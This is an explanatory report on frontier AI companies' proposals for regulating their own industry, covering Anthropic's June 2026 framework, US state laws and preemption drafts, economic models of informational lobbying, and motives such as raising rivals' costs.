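# Judging frontier AI developers' own proposals for regulating their industry

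## What AI companies are asking legislators to enact

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. OpenAI was openly asking for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a competing blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Two months later Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill.

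A company that sends a legislator such a text knows things about its models that committee staff could not find out unaided, and it stands to gain or lose more from the wording than almost anyone else. Neither fact settles whether the proposed rules are good. Both were true of Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In April it restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, that news led the White House, which had been hostile to regulation, to consider government review before release. When Anthropic published its proposed rules in June, it was also preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting.

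The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Capture can develop in an agency over decades, or exist from the start if the industry writes the statute. But whether capture has occurred depends on the regulation's results, so a company's authorship of a text is at most a reason to look for it.

### Four kinds of proposal

Companies that offer voluntary commitments are not asking legislators to enact anything, though they may be asking them to wait. In May 2024 leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models for severe dangers, reduce the risks they found, and publish a safety framework explaining how they do both. This is self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own rules, without legal force. CSIS thinks the light text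 probably reflects weeks of bargaining with the companies before the summit. It also cites a watchdog's tracker of how well the signatories had kept these commitments, on which Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Transparency laws turn developers' promises to publish into a legal duty. In 2025, while the main state bills were under discussion, Anthropic drafted a model for such laws and addressed it to legislators at every level. This Frontier Model Transparency Framework applied only to the largest developers. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found Anthropic's and the Seoul commitments the lightest. It was surprised that Anthropic's had no security measures, since all the others had some. A developer can comply fully with a transparency law even if its safety framework is poor. ARI makes this complaint about the existing state laws, which require companies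 to publish their plans but don't require anyone to judge whether the plans are adequate.

Mandatory testing goes further by having an outside body examine the models and letting the government block or restrict any that are too dangerous. Anthropic's proposal of 10 June 2026, discussed in the next part, takes this approach.

The last kind of proposal is preemption, in which a federal law removes the states' power to make or enforce their own rules on a subject. Companies that face several state laws have an obvious interest in it, but the most precise text of 2026 came from Congress. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically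 regulating the development" of an AI model, but not state laws on how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to pass independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to the audits. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected to the preemption because it would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt to date but thought Congress should not pass it, chiefly because it displaced too much state law.

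Preemption is milder under ARI's blueprint. A developer that meets the federal standard also satisfies any equivalent or weaker state requirement, and states remain free to demand more.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published alongside the framework, explains why the company moved beyond transparency. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might escape its developers' control, but it could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argues that a detailed law written then would probably have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policy, he says, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. So the company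 first backed disclosure, to gather evidence. After Mythos, he considers the evidence sufficient. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft, with technical tests, audits and government power to block or reverse a release.

The legislative detail is in a separate document, in which Anthropic (2026) proposes the following:

- The duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
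- These developers test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could speed up any of those dangers.
- They publish a safety framework and certify every year that they are following it. They publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, when they release a materially more capable model. At least every six months they publish a risk report, which also covers any substantially riskier models they use only in-house. They report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.
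- Within six months of the law's enactment they engage at least one independent evaluator, an outside body with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator sees the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and publishes its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.
- They protect their models and training systems against theft, and regularly attack their own defences to find the gaps.
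- The government can seek civil penalties, scaled to global revenue, from developers that skip the evaluations, fail to publish a framework or fail to report incidents. Lying about compliance is illegal, and the law protects employees who report problems.
- An agency can act when an evaluation is missing, when the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of time or access, or when the findings show a significant risk of catastrophe. It can pursue fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer puts things right and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.
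- Congress overrides state law only if it enacts a regime at least as strong as this one, and then only on the subjects that the regime covers.

The power to block resembles aircraft certification less closely than Amodei's essay suggests. An airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers, but the agency in Anthropic's framework would review reports about models "as deployed", so a developer could release a model before the agency reviewed it. Anthropic also presents remedies and safeguards as a menu from which legislators can choose. One safeguard would make the agency file a lawsuit instead of issuing an order. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, leaving it dependent on findings by the developer or by the evaluator that the developer engaged. The framework therefore allows an agency that can only go to court and rely on others' findings, if legislators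 adopt every safeguard, or one much closer to the FAA, if they adopt none.

Anthropic says it is more confident in some parts of its proposal than in others. The proposal relies on private evaluators, but Anthropic writes that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself.

### American law in late 2026

No general federal statute governs frontier AI, but three states have passed their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. All three are mainly transparency laws, but Illinois also requires developers to undergo outside evaluation. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. The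 same month, the administration used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. By August, ARI complained, it was regularly preventing releases on criteria it did not specify. The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service.

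All of this is the law that stays in force if a proposal fails. It is patchy and in places improvised, but any company's proposal still has to improve on it.

### When a rule has served the public

This report uses the same two conditions to judge whether a rule served the public, both for these proposals and for the older cases from other industries. First, the rule must have left people better off than they would have been without it, weighing the harms it prevented against its downsides, including any delay to the technology's benefits. Second, it must not have been clearly worse than a stronger rule that was achievable at the time.

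Comparing a proposed law with no law is easy to get wrong, because even without it, companies usually do some things voluntarily, courts award damages, and states pass their own laws. A law that requires developers to publish what they already publish benefits the public a little, since they can no longer quietly stop. A federal law that seems reasonable by itself can still be worse than no federal law if it overrides better state laws.

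The test includes the other comparison because political attention is limited. After passing a modest law, a legislature often regards the subject as dealt with, so the modest law may keep a better one from coming to a vote. Judging whether a stronger rule was "within reach" requires evidence, such as a chamber that passed it or a neighbouring state that enacted it. For example, California's legislators added outside evaluation of frontier models to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, while Illinois enacted it the following year. The Illinois law shows that such a rule was possible somewhere, but does little to show that California could have enacted it in 2025. A stricter rule is also not always better. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher California bill, in 2024, he argued that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense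 of security". The word "clearly" in the test allows for honest doubts of this kind.

### How people read the companies' proposals

The best case for listening to the companies is that they know things nobody else does. They run each model before anyone outside does, and they see how it fails. Amodei, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds that regulators often lack the information they need, so their rules end up both burdensome and ineffective. Even ARI, which wants binding federal standards, says that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should have real input into the standards, but it adds that "input is different from authorship". Someone who thinks legislators need the companies' drafts as well as their evidence has to explain why a regulator could not collect the knowledge by inspection. ARI would have a standing team examine each developer, much as the Federal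 Reserve supervises the largest banks. It concedes that Congress would have to provide the money and scarce specialists.

A more suspicious reading is that the proposals protect incumbents. Safety staff and auditors are a much heavier expense for a newcomer than for a large company, so a large company can welcome a rule that hurts it because the rule hurts its rivals more. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this could happen unintentionally, since a threshold drawn at today's frontier will in a few years catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Anthropic's version partly meets this objection by exempting any firm below both its revenue and its spending thresholds, however large the firm's model. The suspicion remains, though, because an incumbent can also back a rule to head off a harsher one, and this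 serves it best when the rule it backs is mild.

Another criticism is that the proposals are too weak. The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls Anthropic's October draft bill regulatory capture because the company sets terms that would require very little of it and weakens the will for anything better. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, takes the company's safety aims more seriously but considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which may be within reach. He also thinks it arguably makes stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, which would make it worse than no rule at all. Neither criticism fully applies to the June framework, which would give government a way to block a model, as the three state laws do not. CSIS's comparison gives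 the general complaint some support. The strictest state bills failed, the ones that became law resemble what the industry was already doing, and CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator. Industry pressure could explain that pattern, but so could legislators' own caution about a new technology.

Ball himself proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers against a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The private bodies would compete, so that better methods of oversight could replace worse ones. He supports neither the companies' drafts nor a powerful central regulator, which he doubts could adapt fast enough to a technology whose developers update their models almost weekly.

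Certifiers competing for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but his opponents aren't the only ones who worry about one. Anthropic's framework discusses "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. ARI would start with government examiners alone, arguing that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. If one develops, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each area of risk, one it chooses and one the government assigns.

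## When a self-interested adviser can be believed

A frontier developer that wants a particular law usually argues for it by telling legislators things they don't know about its AI models. Economists call this informational lobbying, as opposed to lobbying with money or votes. Since the early 1980s they have built mathematical models of it to work out when a legislator should believe an adviser who has a stake in the decision. In these models, the legislator knows roughly what the adviser wants and discounts its advice accordingly, and the adviser knows that she will.

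The models differ mainly in what the adviser can do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into models where the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie and models where it can say anything. The paper studies cases between these two.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) began the second family. It studied what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check.

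A small example shows most of their result. Let the strictness of a safety rule run from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest conceivable). The right strictness depends on how dangerous the technology is. The company knows the right value, while the legislator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She wants the rule as close as possible to the right value, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size. The company wants the rule to be 0.1 laxer than the right value, and this difference of 0.1 is called its bias.

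If the legislator takes the company's figure at face value and the right value is 0.7, the company says 0.6 and gets what it wants. If she knows the bias and adds 0.1 to every figure, the company says 0.5 to get 0.6 again. Whatever correction she makes, the company can lower its figure further without penalty, so an exact figure from the company is useless to her.

A vaguer statement can still be worth something. Say the company uses only two messages, "light rules will do" and "strict rules are needed", and sends the first whenever the right value is below some cutoff c. A legislator who hears "light" then does best to pick the middle of the range from 0 to c, and one who hears "strict" picks the middle of the range from c to 1. This arrangement is stable only if a company exactly at the cutoff doesn't care which message it sends. Otherwise, companies just to one side would switch. The policy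 that company wants, c − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two policies on offer:

c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

The solution is c = 0.7. "Light" means the right value is between 0 and 0.7, and the legislator sets 0.35. "Strict" means it is between 0.7 and 1, and she sets 0.85. A company that knows the right value is 0.8 would like a rule of 0.7. It admits that strict rules are needed because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is, and 0.35 is too lax even for the company.

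If the policy is set at the midpoint of a range of length L, the average squared error over that range is L²/12. Without advice, the legislator picks 0.5 and her expected squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages, it is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or 0.031. The advice therefore removes more than 60% of her expected error, even though she rightly distrusts the adviser and cannot check the adviser's claims.

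The two messages aren't equally informative. "Strict" narrows the possibilities to a range 0.3 wide, while "light" leaves one 0.7 wide and moves her only from 0.5 to 0.35. A company with a known taste for lax rules tells a legislator most when it speaks against that taste. (If it might secretly like strict rules, this no longer follows.)

For a general bias b the cutoff is 0.5 + 2b. At b = 0.25 it reaches 1, so the company would say "light" whatever it knew, and the legislator learns nothing. This can happen even when the two share a good deal of interest, since the company still wants stricter rules when the danger is greater. Smaller biases allow finer advice. At 0.05 the company can use three messages, and the expected error falls to 0.016. Sobel and Crawford proved the general version, in which the adviser in effect reports only the interval that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford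 and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, an experimental test of a later theory of legislative advice, gives some support, finding that more extreme biases reduced the information that got through.

By the same arithmetic, the legislator does better to enact whatever the company writes than to listen to its advice and decide for herself. The rule is then 0.1 too lax almost every time, but its expected squared error is about 0.009, less than a third of the 0.031 from listening and deciding. The company's text contains everything it knows, and that outweighs the small constant bias. This result is awkward for anyone who objects on principle to companies drafting the rules that would bind them.

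I would not put much weight on this as practical advice, and two conditions explain why.

The legislature must bind itself not to amend the text. A company that proposes 0.6 has revealed that the right value is 0.7, so a legislator free to change the number would do so, and a company that expected this would not have proposed 0.6. The legislator must also be confident that the company's bias is small. With a bias of 0.4, the company's own rule has an expected error of about 0.117, which is worse than her uninformed guess. The case for forbidding amendments looked weaker in the laboratory than in theory. When the advisers' biases were less extreme, the distributional gain from allowing amendments outweighed the informational gain from forbidding them.

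### Evidence that a company can withhold but not fake

Besides making claims, companies hold test results, and an outsider can rerun a test or a court can punish a false report. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this situation, now known as verifiable disclosure, as a "persuasion game". His main example is a salesman with data about a product, but he also mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator. The salesman may report or conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false.

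Suppose a developer has tested how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 100. All scores are equally likely, the developer wants the laxest rule it can get, and the legislator sets strictness according to the score she expects. If she at first assumes that a silent developer has the average score, 50, every developer below 50 publishes its score to get a laxer rule, and only those above 50 stay silent. Those developers average 75, so she raises her estimate to 75, and developers between 50 and 75 then publish too. Her estimate for the silent developers rises to 87.5, then to about 94, and keeps rising until she assumes that any silent developer scored 100. At that point every developer publishes, except perhaps one with a score of 100, which has nothing to gain either way.

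In Milgrom's proof, any company can publish its results, so none has to accept a harsher judgement than those results deserve. A legislator who draws correct inferences is right on average, so if she judges no company too harshly, she cannot judge any too leniently either. This works even if she cannot compel disclosure, as long as she is willing to treat silence as bad news.

The buyer does need time to read the data. In a second version of the game, she can take in only some of it, and the salesman shows her the most favourable pieces. If a developer has twenty test results and a committee has time for three, the developer will show it the three most reassuring. The committee should infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three.

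Milgrom points out that his argument also rests on a stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggests modelling a case in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the seller has, but leaves that problem for others. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, took it up in 1985 and found that managers can keep bad news hidden when investors cannot tell whether the managers have any news.

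In the developer example, suppose the legislator thinks there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. Companies with high scores can then stay silent and pass for untested ones. They do so if their score is above t, the score she attributes to silent companies. The silent group consists of the untested half, whose average is 50, and the tested companies with scores above t, whose average is (100 + t)/2. Setting the average of the whole group equal to t gives t ≈ 59. A developer whose model scored 95 therefore stays silent and receives the rule suited to a score of 59.

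If she is 90% sure that the company ran the test, she will treat silence as a result of 76, and that figure approaches 100 only as her doubt disappears. A law could remove the doubt without requiring publication, by requiring developers either to run a specified test or to declare truthfully whether they had run it. Anthropic's June framework would require that outside evaluators have access to unredacted reports, which would also reduce doubt because the evaluators could tell whether a company had reported everything it knows.

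Being checkable makes a claim more credible only if someone sometimes checks it. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, considered politicians who would like to rely on a lobbyist without the effort of verification. If they never verify, the lobbyist can lie safely, and its claims are no longer credible. But they don't have to verify everything. For example, if a company gains 6 from a successful lie and loses 24 from an exposed one, lying is no longer worthwhile once politicians check more than one claim in five. If the company loses almost nothing when exposed, they would need to check nearly every claim.

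### Spending that would not pay a liar

A legislator who cannot check any of a company's claims may still learn from what the company is willing to give up. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it is informative because it would not be worthwhile for someone whose claim was false. Potters and van Winden modeled this in 1992, and Grossman and Helpman's *Special Interest Politics* (2001) has a chapter on costly lobbying.

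Suppose a company asks for mandatory safety testing and says that the danger is real. The rule is worth 10 to the company if the danger is real, since an accident at any developer would damage the whole industry, and 4 if it isn't, perhaps because customers find the rule reassuring. The legislator doubts the danger and won't pass the rule on the company's word. The company then visibly spends 6 on its campaign. A company that knew there was no danger would not spend 6 to get something worth 4, so the legislator can conclude that the danger is real. Any sum between 4 and 10 would support the same conclusion, whatever the money buys.

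Smaller sums are weaker evidence, though not always worthless. Suppose the campaign costs only 2, the rule is worth 4 to the company, and the legislator puts the chance of real danger at one in four but will pass the rule only if the chance is at least one in two. A company that knows of a real danger always campaigns, while one that knows there is none campaigns a third of the time. A campaign then raises her estimate to exactly one half, so she learns something but can't be sure the danger is real. She passes the rule after half of campaigns, so a bluff gains the company 4 × ½ = 2 on average, which equals its cost.

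If the rule also hurts a rival, and that is worth 5 to the company, the rule's value to the company rises to 15 if the danger is real and 9 if it isn't, so spending 6 pays in both cases. A legislator who knows about this benefit can ignore any spending below 9 and still learn from a larger sum. If she doesn't know, she will mistake a commercial manoeuvre for proof of danger. And if the company wants the rule only for its effect on the rival, the rule is worth the same to it whether or not the danger is real, so she can't learn anything about the danger from how much it spends.

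A large lobbying budget is weak evidence that a company believes its own arguments, since spending millions can make sense either way when the rules at stake are worth billions to it. Holding back a product is more promising evidence, because the company gives up revenue. Anthropic did this when it restricted Mythos in April 2026, and that decision is arguably better evidence of its beliefs than anything in its written proposals. How much better depends on how much publicity or standing with the government a company with a harmless model would have gained by doing the same, which outsiders can only guess.

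### A second opinion from someone with other interests

A legislator rarely hears from one company alone. Whether more advisers help depends on what they want.

The simplest case is when the committee can verify the evidence. Suppose a developer and a safety group both have the same four sound studies of a model, two reassuring and two alarming. The developer sends the committee the reassuring studies and the safety group sends the alarming ones. The committee sees all four, even if its members never think about what each side is leaving out. Two developers who both wanted lax rules would send only the two reassuring studies. Milgrom and John Roberts made the general point in 1986 that competition between advisers with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a lack of sophistication in the person they advise.

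In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled cheap talk from two biased experts who speak in turn. They found that consulting both never helps if they lean in the same direction and always helps if they lean in opposite directions. If opposed experts can rebut each other, they may reveal everything they know.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) describes how to construct an exception for advisers who report at the same time. Two companies both want laxer rules, and the legislator adopts the stricter of their two figures. If the right value is 0.7 and one company says so, the other can't bring the rule down by saying 0.5, so it may as well tell the truth. But if the companies meet beforehand and agree to say 0.6, neither has any reason to break the agreement. Battaglini also shows that the exception fails if each adviser has even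 a tiny chance of being mistaken, because disagreement is then no longer proof that someone lied.

Opposed advisers can reveal everything on a single question too, if their biases are small enough relative to the range of possibilities. But to keep them honest, the legislator must threaten to respond to disagreement with a rule so extreme that both would regret it. If the company says 0.4 and the safety group says 0.5, for example, she might have to threaten a rule of 1. Those two reports give her no sensible reason to conclude that the answer is 1, and the arrangement also fails once honest mistakes are possible.

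Battaglini's main result concerns laws that settle more than one question, as nearly all do. His example is the US House of Representatives' debate on the Clean Air Act in 1977. The car industry argued almost entirely about jobs, and the environmentalists almost entirely about health. Together they gave the House a good deal of information, despite their strong biases.

Suppose a legislator must decide how strict tests should be and how small a developer the law should cover. A large developer wants tests 0.3 laxer than she does but agrees with her about coverage. An association of start-ups wants the law to cover fewer firms but agrees with her about the tests. She should believe the developer only about coverage and the start-ups only about testing. Neither can then gain by lying, because each report affects only the question on which its sender agrees with her. If strictness were the only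 question, a bias of 0.3 would prevent her from learning anything from the developer. Here, even a larger bias would do no harm. The published version of Battaglini's paper (2002) states that full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest.

The advisers' interests don't have to divide neatly between the headings of a bill. If each wants to pull the law in a different direction, the legislator can ask each about the mixture of the two questions on which it has nothing to gain by misleading. This fails only when both pull along the same line, for instance when two developers want laxer tests and more preemption in the same proportions. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore useful as rival advisers only so far as their wishes differ in this sense. Battaglini's arrangement still works despite small mistakes and, in his main case, secret agreements between the advisers.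 The advisers don't need to know each other's exact aims, but the legislator must know which way each leans.

For AI, the hardest assumption to meet is that both advisers know the facts. A start-up association or a safety group has usually not run the tests on a frontier model, so it can't correct a developer that misdescribes the results. It can still argue against the developer, but the legislator is back to relying on one informed party. Giving independent evaluators the same access as the company's own staff would help, as long as their interests don't simply follow those of the company that pays them.

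### What businesses tell US agencies about AI

Little evidence exists on how companies advise governments about AI, but their public comments to US agencies are open to inspection. Before making rules, these agencies usually publish a notice and must consider the comments that anyone sends in. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, examined the evidence in these comments. It tested the concern about "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control of decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

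The researchers searched the Federal Register for notices about AI and kept 40 strongly related to the subject that had led to a government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed mass mailings, files without usable text and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the cited sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation.

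Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. In texts of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The gap was widest for citations of research. The table shows Tran and colleagues' estimates, with the business rate set to 1. An asterisk marks a rate that does not differ reliably from the business rate.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
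|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited far more law and government material than the firms did. The researchers suggest a division of labour, in which companies speak from experience and their associations make the legal case.

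Citations are verifiable evidence, since an agency can look them up. If agencies treated a lack of evidence as harshly as Milgrom's buyer does, businesses would have good reason to cite at least as much as their critics. Businesses cite less, which suggests that agencies don't penalise unsupported claims much, or that companies make their case elsewhere. The researchers note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. Companies may also cite less because they know most about how their own systems behave, which a comment can describe without citing anything. The study counts citations, so it would miss such evidence.

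The researchers also expected businesses to cite themselves more than others do, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but businesses did not. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but just 38 commenters produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The paper's discussion nonetheless says that businesses most often refer to their own research. This contradicts its own figures, in which 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, against 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out for relying on preprints, papers that had not yet been through peer review, when they cited their own research. Preprints made up 64% of it, compared with 39% for universities.

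Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear of information capture, and that the risk lies with a small set of organisations that keep introducing their own evidence. They call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who broaden them. The second label seems generous, because a group can cite every kind of source and still choose only those that favour its position. The researchers did not record which policies each comment supported, and they acknowledge that they measure only a capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence.

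The findings have other limits that matter as much for a legislator. The researchers did not examine how commenters used each citation. More than half of the sources were websites, ranging from technical reports to company blogs, and the researchers do not know what most of them contain. Self-citations are also easier to detect in research papers than on websites, which may make universities look worse than businesses. The business category covers any firm that commented on AI, so the results are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. The researchers also could not measure whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the 40 notices never led to a regulation. They cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

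## Why a company may want to be regulated

A legislator can correct for bias in a company's advice only if she knows the direction of the bias, which is hard to tell when the company asks for regulation of its own business. The company may want protection from competitors, from a harsher law, or from the effects of an accident at a careless rival. Economists have mostly studied these motives one at a time, but a company can have several at once, and they can influence its position on different clauses of the same bill.

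### The motives

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued against the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. He claimed that an industry normally obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can keep new firms out or stop existing ones from undercutting each other, which no company can do alone. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though his article is now closely associated with the idea.

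Stigler said that this happens "as a rule", with exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. An essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, treats "as a rule" as an obvious overclaim. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, considers capture likely in AI because the technology changes fast, officials know less than the companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball is less sure, because technology firms in recent decades have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from many other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

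In Stigler's account, an industry acts as a group, but a single company can also use a rule against the rest of its industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when this is profitable. In its model, one dominant firm shares a market with many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own unit cost does. For example, a rule might add $3 to the small firms' unit cost and $1 to the dominant firm's, and push the price up by $2. The dominant firm would earn an extra dollar on every unit it still sells. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require a period of losses or the rivals' bankruptcy. It works badly if customers would rather go without the product than pay more.

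Safety rules for AI impose mostly fixed costs, since an audit or a security team costs much the same however many customers a developer has. Theory on how companies profit by raising their rivals' costs has concentrated on variable costs, but Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, found a range of fixed costs for which the strategy is also profitable. Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion spends 0.3% of its revenue on compliance. A company with sales of $100 million and a profit of $20 million spends 30% of its revenue and loses $10 million a year. If the smaller company closes and half its customers move to the larger one, the larger company gains $50 million in sales. At 70 cents of profit on each extra dollar, it earns another $35 million, which is more than it spends on compliance.

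An exemption for small firms, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, removes most of the advantage a company could gain over smaller rivals through regulation. Critics still accuse Anthropic of proposing rules that would burden open-source rivals. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, faced a similar accusation when it backed federal regulation of tobacco.

Experts on AI policy have not generally considered companies' use of regulation against competitors the main danger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and only three discussed it. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products and so were not trying to build such barriers. That argument has weakened since early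 2024.

A rule that hurts rivals may still help the public. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled a regulator that sets a pollution standard, waits to see what technology companies develop, and then revises the standard. A monopolist has a reason to hold back innovation, because any progress will bring a stricter standard. A company with competitors also has a reason to innovate, because a stricter standard will raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Puller mentions the appliance maker Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. In his model, this rivalry can offset some of the harm caused by the regulator's inability to commit to a standard in advance. He assumes that the regulator knows the costs and cares only about the general welfare, which Stigler's followers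 would dispute.

Companies can also benefit from regulation that others support on principle. Bruce Yandle, an economist then working in the US government, described this in 1983 with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call such an alliance "the green and the greedy" and recommend that environmentalists look for more of them. The risk for the principled partner is in the law's details, because a safety group may care mainly that Congress passes some law on dangerous AI, while the company cares about each definition in it. Accusing others of being bootleggers can also be self-interested.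 Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that complain of regulatory capture, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has opposed AI regulation.

A company can also head off a threatened law by voluntarily doing enough that campaigning for the law is no longer worth the effort. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. If a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would take effort worth 3, the public gains 7 by campaigning. A company that offers voluntary measures worth slightly more than 7 avoids the campaign and the last, perhaps most expensive, part of what the law would have required, and nobody is worse off. Puller notes that their data on releases of toxic chemicals fit the theory. But the public has to be able to tell whether the company is keeping its promise, and to restart the campaign easily if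 it stops. Otherwise the company can wait until people lose interest and then do less.

A company may also want a single federal rule instead of fifty state laws. Differences between state laws on reports, deadlines and definitions cost money without making anyone safer, and sometimes a company cannot obey two of the laws at once. But a request for uniformity usually comes with a request for a particular level of strictness. A company that objected only to the differences would accept a federal rule as strict as the strictest state's. If a company opposes that too, it partly wants a weaker rule.

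A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them further spending and makes competitors meet the same standard. Another expert thought that some companies back rules for political advantage when a competitor is doing something unpopular. A third said that some companies accept that public health and safety should be a priority, and a fourth said that some genuinely support regulation but that more self-interested companies can co-opt their positions.

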